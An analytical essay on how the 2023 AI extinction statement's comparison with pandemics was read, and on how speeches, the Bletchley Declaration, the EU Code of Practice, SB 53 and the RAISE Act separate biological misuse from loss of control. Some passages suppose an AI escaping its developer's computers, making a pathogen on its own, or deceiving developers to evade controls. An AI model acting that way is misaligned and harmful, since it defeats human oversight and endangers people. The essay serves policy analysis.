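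Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the researchers' survey. He doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit properly. For an AI-made pandemic, that would mean a separate estimate for each step, from making the pathogen to killing the last survivors. Such an analysis would be much more useful than another survey median, but far slower, and several estimates would still rest on judgment.

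Polls of the public have mostly followed the simpler approach. In the questionnaire from *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents use a slider to estimate the likelihood that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two. The slider starts at zero, which may lower their answers. Respondents don't have to say how they imagine extinction happening.

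### The missing experiment

Commentators have inferred that the public confuses pandemics as an analogy with pandemics as a mechanism, largely from the way people write about the 2023 statement, but no one has measured this confusion. To test whether mentioning pandemics causes it, researchers would need to show different wordings to people chosen at random and ask what they understood. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

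In 2023, Rethink Priorities suggested testing whether messages about AI do better or worse when they mention extinction or other global priorities. YouGov had already run a similar experiment on a different subject, the proposed six-month pause in AI development. It gave people one of three descriptions of the pause. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the supporters' fears and 60 percent with both sides' arguments. Wording made little difference in that experiment, which is a reason not to assume that mentioning extinction or other global priorities matters a great deal.

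An experiment could compare three versions of the statement. One group would read the 2023 statement as it stands. A second would read that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, with no comparison. A third would read that it should be a priority because AI could be used to create a pandemic. Everyone would then say whether they agreed and, more importantly, describe in their own words how they thought AI might cause extinction. If the first group mentioned disease much more often than the second, the word "pandemics" would be leading readers to think of disease as a mechanism.

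A study of fewer than 1,200 people would be enough to test this. With about 390 people in each of three groups, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 59 to 49 percent, using the usual standard of statistical significance. Rethink Priorities surveyed about twice as many people in two days in June 2023.

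## What governments and developers did with each reading

Governments responded to the 2023 statement before learning how the public understood it. Over the next three years, officials quoted it in speeches, and legislators wrote rules about some of the dangers that prompted it. Whether those responses fit the warning depends on how its mention of pandemics is read, because treating pandemics as an analogy for AI risk supports different policies from treating them as a mechanism.

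### What each reading asks for

Someone persuaded by the analogy will want institutions for AI like those the world has tried to build for pandemics and nuclear war. The World Health Organization coordinates a permanent network of laboratories that tracks influenza, and international rules require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites. Equivalents for AI might include a public body that tests new models, a requirement that companies report serious incidents, and agreements between countries on how to respond. Governments would have to set these up before anyone had proved that AI could cause extinction, because the argument for them is that proof might come too late.

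Such institutions can be useful whatever route a disaster takes, but this makes it hard to tell whether they work. A testing institute could publish excellent reports for ten years without changing any company's plans.

Treating pandemics as a mechanism supports barriers at particular steps, such as models that refuse dangerous questions about biology, and early detection and vaccines in case an attacker succeeds anyway. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also screen orders by comparing them with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included a requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

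Researchers can test these barriers directly, as they did in the MIT study of DNA suppliers that Dario Amodei cited, but nobody can run a comparable test of whether an international panel has made extinction less likely.

Some measures make sense on either reading. Detecting outbreaks early makes a country safer whether the pathogen comes from a bat, a terrorist or an AI system. A testing institute can check models both for dangerous knowledge of biology and for signs that they resist control.

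### Two errors

Anyone who confuses the two uses could wrongly conclude that biological safeguards address the whole warning about extinction, or that doubts about AI-made pathogens refute it.

The hypothetical forecaster from the discussion of double counting gave AI a 10 percent chance of causing extinction this century, and 1.5 of those 10 points came from pathogens made with or by AI. If governments and companies blocked every such pathogen, her estimate would fall to 8.5 percent at best. It might fall less, because some of the 1.5 points come from AI systems acting for themselves. A system that couldn't make a virus might try something else, and it would have more alternatives than a terrorist whose only skill is biology.

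The safeguards also work less well against an AI system than against a person. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers protects against misuse by the model's users, but it might be missing if the system escaped to computers its developer didn't control. DNA screening could still hinder the system, unless it found someone with a credible address to place the order.

The same numbers illustrate the second mistake. If biologists proved that AI could never help anyone make a pathogen, the forecaster should still put the risk at 8.5 percent or more. Another forecaster might also start at 10 percent but get 9 of those points from pathogens, in which case the proof could lower her estimate to 1 percent. Doubts about pathogens should therefore reassure people only to the extent that their fear rested on pathogens, and the 2023 signatories didn't say how much of theirs did.

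The two mistakes could also reinforce each other. A minister who thinks the extinction warning is about germs may hear that novices with chatbots did no better in the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and conclude that he can stop worrying about AI altogether.

### From the statement to official speech

Officials have mentioned pandemics, biological weapons and extinction in different combinations:

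| Official text | Compares AI with pandemics | Names a biological danger from AI | Mentions extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak's response to the statement, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, in the statement he shared |
| Ursula von der Leyen's address, September 2023 | Yes, by quoting the statement | No | Yes, by quoting the statement |
| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Yes, by quoting the statement | Yes, as misuse | Yes, after a sentence on loss of control |
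| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Yes, under biotechnology | No |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | No | Yes | Not in its list of risks |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | No | Yes | Not in its findings or definitions |

The comparison and the word "extinction" appear in the speeches but not in the three later texts, which countries had to agree on or companies had to follow. All three texts include biological danger and loss of control as separate items.

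Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* also quotes him telling broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports that AI "poses an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars". The signatories had ranked the risks as priorities, whereas Sunak's wording likened the risks themselves, and it could also mean that pandemics are an existential risk. But he was describing what people had heard, and he didn't suggest that AI would start a pandemic.

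The press made the comparison stronger, as it had when reporting the statement itself. On 7 June the radio station LBC ran *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) on its website, reporting that Sunak "appeared to acknowledge" this while hoping to avoid "scaremongering".

At London Tech Week that month, an interviewer asked Sunak whether he believed there was an existential risk. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he first talked about jobs and the "risk of misuse", and said that people have always used technology to do bad things. He then turned to AI systems with abilities their creators hadn't foreseen, and only at that point mentioned risks that "some would call existential" and others would rank alongside pandemics or nuclear war. Even speaking off the cuff, he kept misuse separate from the danger that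 people were comparing with pandemics.

Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole statement to the European Parliament on 13 September in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023), as an example of "very real threats" that Europe shouldn't underestimate. She didn't say how AI might cause extinction. Her passage on AI doesn't mention biological weapons, and it mentions health only as something that AI will improve.

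She went on to ask for guardrails, common governance and responsible innovation, including a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The analogy supports roughly this kind of international institution, one that doesn't depend on any single route to disaster. Oddly, she modelled it on a climate body, although the signatories had left climate change out of their sentence. The choice matters because the IPCC can only inform governments and has no inspectors.

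Sunak asked for an IPCC-style panel too, in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. The speech is the hardest of the official texts to classify because it makes the comparison with pandemics and warns about biological weapons within a few sentences. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, first warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He then turned to terrorists, and to criminals who use AI for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Finally, he said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through superintelligence. He followed this with the word "Indeed" and quoted the 2023 statement in full.

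The word "indeed" ties the quotation to the sentence just before it, so Sunak presented extinction as a result of losing control of AI. He mentioned biological weapons in a different part of his list and didn't link them to extinction. A listener could easily miss this, because the whole passage takes under a minute to read aloud and only one sentence separates the quotation from the mention of terrorists and criminals. Without that sentence, "indeed" would tie extinction to weapons and crime. One online copy of the Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) lacks that sentence, although the newspaper may not have made the cut.

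The same report's headline keeps the idea of a priority. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) turned it into a claim about size and attributed the warning to Sunak, but he had told his audience that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen.

His proposals also fit the analogy much better than the mechanism. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, a summit the following week and the expert panel. He argued against rushing to regulate, saying it was hard to write sensible laws for something people didn't yet fully understand. Biological weapons came first in his list of dangers, but he announced no measure aimed specifically at them, such as DNA screening. The institute could test for them along with other dangers.

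### What the countries signed at Bletchley

Before the summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described the meeting's subject as risks "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms".

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration does not mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war. Its strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which could describe anything from a severe cyberattack to human extinction.

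The countries distinguished "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". Because "such risks" covers both kinds, the declaration allows for the possibility that an AI system does something dangerous in biology without anyone asking it to. Sunak's list left out this possibility because it presented biological weapons as a tool for people.

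Nothing in the declaration suggests that diplomats left out the comparison with pandemics because they noticed it was confusing. Some governments may have found "extinction" too strong or too speculative, and a text that so many countries have to approve usually loses its most striking words.

The countries at the summit agreed to share evidence about risks and to support an international network of researchers. A ministerial statement on the summit, published by UK Parliament, also lists a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio. That project grew into the International AI Safety Report.

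### Rules that keep the routes apart

Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the first major set of rules to treat biological weapons and loss of control as separate risks. The Code names him among the chairs for its safety and security chapter, which applies to developers of the most advanced models. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the chairs describe the Code as a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act.

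Companies that sign must always assess four risks. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design or release a weapon. Another is loss of control, which the drafters define as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other two are large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

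CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers have to keep assessing and reducing risks until every one is acceptable. This guards against the first of the two errors, because a company that has made its model useless to bioterrorists still has to show that people can shut the model down. It also guards against the second, because a company with good evidence that its model is bad at biology still has to assess whether people can control it.

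The Code sets no minimum number of deaths. It relies on the EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk", which covers significant effects on the EU market from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Extinction would qualify, but it isn't mentioned in this definition or in the list of four risks. The closest wording is that some systemic risks may be "permanently irreversible".

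The drafters make no comparison with pandemics, but they adopted part of what the analogy supports, a rule that companies prepare for risks before those risks are proven. Companies that sign recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess because they lack good data. They also agree to consider where AI development is heading when they identify risks.

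California's legislators were more exact about harm. SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things, as set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI legislation:

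- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

In their findings, the legislators likewise name "biological attacks, and loss of control" as separate examples. They don't mention extinction there or in the definition, which doesn't distinguish 51 deaths from eight billion.

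The definition probably covers only two of the three versions of an AI-made pandemic. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help falls under the first item. A rogue AI that makes and releases a virus isn't helping anyone, but it would be covered because it would be committing mass murder without supervision and evading control. If a civilian laboratory made a risky virus with AI's help and accidentally let it escape, the case would probably fall outside the definition because the virus wasn't a weapon. The EU's drafters covered more of these cases by including accidents.

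The legislators also built a form of uplift test into SB 53 by excluding the risk from information that a model gives out if people can already find it, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot therefore doesn't create a catastrophic risk under the law by repeating what is in a microbiology textbook.

The requirement of a single incident excludes David Krueger's gradual scenario, in which people give up control voluntarily and no model has to evade anyone. The EU's definition of loss of control also fits this scenario poorly because it concerns a particular model. However, the Code asks companies to look beyond the four listed risks, including at threats to "society as a whole" and the concentration of power.

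SB 53 also gives earlier warning of deceptive models than of biological misuse. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law's list of reportable incidents has no equivalent for biology, so a user who tried and failed to design a pathogen with a model's help would not trigger a report.

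New York's legislators first chose a higher threshold for their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes a bill aimed at "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's legal alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. This lowered the casualty threshold by about half, which probably had more to do with giving companies one standard in both states than with a new view of the danger. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The New York law takes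 effect on 1 January 2027.

Distinguishing the two routes doesn't guarantee that anyone will do much about either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law doesn't require companies to reduce the risks they find. The objection is largely right. A large developer must publish a plan describing its approach to mitigation and then follow it, but the law sets no standard for how good the plan has to be.

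Policymakers still pay attention to loss of control, even with the focus on biology. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite SB 53, the EU Code and a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal as recent frameworks that address it. They see growing interest among policymakers in Europe and the United States.

### Separate thresholds inside the companies

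EU and California rules both push developers to set separate thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's Code must define levels of risk and decide what safeguards each level needs, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

Anthropic already judges biological and chemical capability separately from misalignment, as in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of the model. The biological thresholds, like those the company applied to Mythos 5.1 that month, concern what a model could help people do. Several more steps would have to follow before anyone died, and many more before humanity went extinct.

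Judging the two areas separately makes it harder to present a good result in one as reassurance about the other. But some dangers involve both. A model that made a pathogen for its own purposes would have to be both capable in biology and misaligned, and a company could miss the combination if one team tested how well the model helps people with biology and another looked for bad behaviour in ordinary office tasks. The EU's drafters describe their types of risk as overlapping in some cases and warn that one systemic risk can trigger another.

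### What caused what

Much of this happened after the 2023 statement, but not necessarily because of it. On 24 May 2023, six days before the statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Panickssery (2023) pointed out the same evening, in *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*, that the government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The £100 million taskforce that Sunak praised in October dates from April. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field was talking about extinction from AI.

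The summit is a better candidate for an effect of the statement. The British government announced it on 7 June, eight days after the statement, and Sunak said in his October speech that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. His speech is direct evidence that the warnings mattered, though a politician's account of his own motives needs some caution. But it is evidence that he was influenced by who gave the warnings, and he might well have been just as impressed by the same people if their sentence had ended at "global priority", before the comparison with pandemics.

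The documented effects of confusing the two uses are on wording. The 2023 statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority alongside pandemics. Headline writers reported that the two risks were similar in size, and Sunak described them as alike. Both stretched the analogy, but neither the speeches nor the laws present the statement as a warning about an AI-made pandemic.

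Confusion between the two readings may have steered money towards biological safeguards and away from research on control, and doubts about AI-made pathogens may have led a government to drop stronger rules, but both claims are conjecture. The British institute is a possible example of the first. Sunak announced it in the speech that quoted the extinction statement, and in February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and stressed threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. But ministers had plenty of other reasons to prefer the word "security", and the institute still studies loss of control. To show that confusion played a part, a historian would need evidence such as a memo in which an official proposed responding to the extinction warning by funding work on pathogens.
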